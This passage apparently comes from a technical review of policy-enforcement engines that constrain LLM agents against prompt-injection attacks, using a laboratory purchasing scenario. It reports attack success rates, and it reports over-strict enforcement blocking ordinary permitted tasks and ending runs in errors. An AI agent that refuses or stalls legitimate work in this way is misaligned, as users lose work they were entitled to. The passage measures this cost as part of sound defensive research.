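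Nikolaou and colleagues examined the translations themselves. In 85 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, the actions that a model extracted from the request exactly matched those in a known correct solution. The model filled in templates such as "a requires eventual b", and ordinary code turned these into temporal logic. When models wrote the formulas directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced a fully valid set for only 12 of the 97 tasks, often because it invented names for tools or conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 96. A valid formula can still express the wrong rule, as the first version of rule C did, but in 20 controlled cases the formulas produced from templates were all equivalent to handwritten ones.

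Tiffany and colleagues found that policies looser than necessary accounted for 2% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16% of those on Toolathlon. One policy contained a misspelled argument name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Others limited the agent to a folder when they could have specified the exact file.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that a translation has at least one formal rule for every requirement in the text, and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. For rule D, the first check would reveal that a translator had left out the ban on false alarms.

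A generated policy can also change from one run to the next. To avoid this, *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy fixed and has a language model answer only five set questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments. Its decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that judged each call directly, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare MetaPermit with policies generated for each task. The laboratory's five rules rarely change, so its managers can have them translated and checked once. Progent can combine fixed policies like these with generated ones.

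### When a policy is too strict

Enforcement can raise or lower the share of tasks an agent completes, depending on the benchmark. On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, FORGE raised the average share of completed airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. On AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The results probably differ because following company policy is part of a customer-service task, so blocking a forbidden refund steers the agent towards the right answer. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, which is also how the attacks work, so blocking attacks can also block ordinary tasks.

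CaMeLoT and CaMeL both rejected the plans for 17 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks in a test without attacks. The planner wasn't allowed to repair plans that broke a security rule, so this figure probably overstates how many tasks would be rejected in normal use.

An agent can often recover from a refusal if it has another way to reach its goal. On Toolathlon, the agent found an acceptable alternative within one retry for 84% of the calls that Sapien blocked. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, about four in five refused episodes still reached a compliant outcome. On AgentDojo, Sapien mostly blocked the one action that the task required, so an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. In one case, the policy required an exact match, but the user had asked for "London Luxury Hotel" and the database listed "London Luxury".

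The purchasing agent could have the same problem as the hotel booking agent. If the policy names the approved supplier as "Alfa Ltd" but the catalogue lists it as "Alfa", the agent can't buy the reagent from that supplier. The engine would report no violation, even though the shelf stays empty and the agent misses rule E's deadline.

### The case against deontic languages

These engines weaken the argument for deontic languages. Between them, they can enforce a spending total, block unapproved suppliers and detect missing records. Their developers have tested them on hundreds of agent tasks, whereas Joshi and colleagues tested AgenticRei on none. Agent-C can even express rule D, except for the one-hour limit. An After rule requires an alert after any order from an unapproved supplier, and a Before rule forbids an alert unless such an order came first.

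However, rules B and D don't work together in Agent-C. As in an electronic institution, the duty to send an alert can arise only if the laboratory drops rule B and lets the order through. The order then no longer counts as a breach. The "error" at the end of a run also doesn't identify which rule failed.

With FORGE, the laboratory could work around this by defining a predicate Breach(x) for orders from unapproved suppliers, letting those orders through, and refusing to end the run until the agent has sent an alert about each one. However, as in Dougherty and colleagues' model of obligations, the language does not mark the alert as a remedy for the breach.

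These engines' rules, like the temporal formula for rule C, generally don't specify who has to file the record. They also don't identify anyone who could demand or waive it, whereas an eFLINT duty specifies its claimant.

Exceptions raise the question of who has the authority to make them. In Sapien, the user's request is the only source of authority, and the engine doesn't check whether the request is proper. If a staff member tells the agent to buy from Gamma, the generated policy will permit it, whatever the procurement office has decided. FORGE can make an action depend on an approval, but its denials always override permissions, as in Cedar. Progent comes closest to ranking authorities. It applies fixed policies in order of priority, and a lower one decides only the calls that no higher one mentions. Because Progent ranks whole policies, the laboratory could let rule E override rule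 B only by moving the emergency permission into a policy above the procurement office's.

Agent-C handles the conflict between rules B and E by checking whether any compliant future exists. Suppose a tool call reports the shortage, and rule E then requires an order from any supplier. The solver can satisfy both rules with a hypothetical order from Alfa, because it has no information that Alfa is out of stock. The run continues until the agent gives up, and then ends as an error. If rule E instead requires an order from Gamma, no compliant future exists after the report, so Agent-C refuses the report, as an accountability check would.
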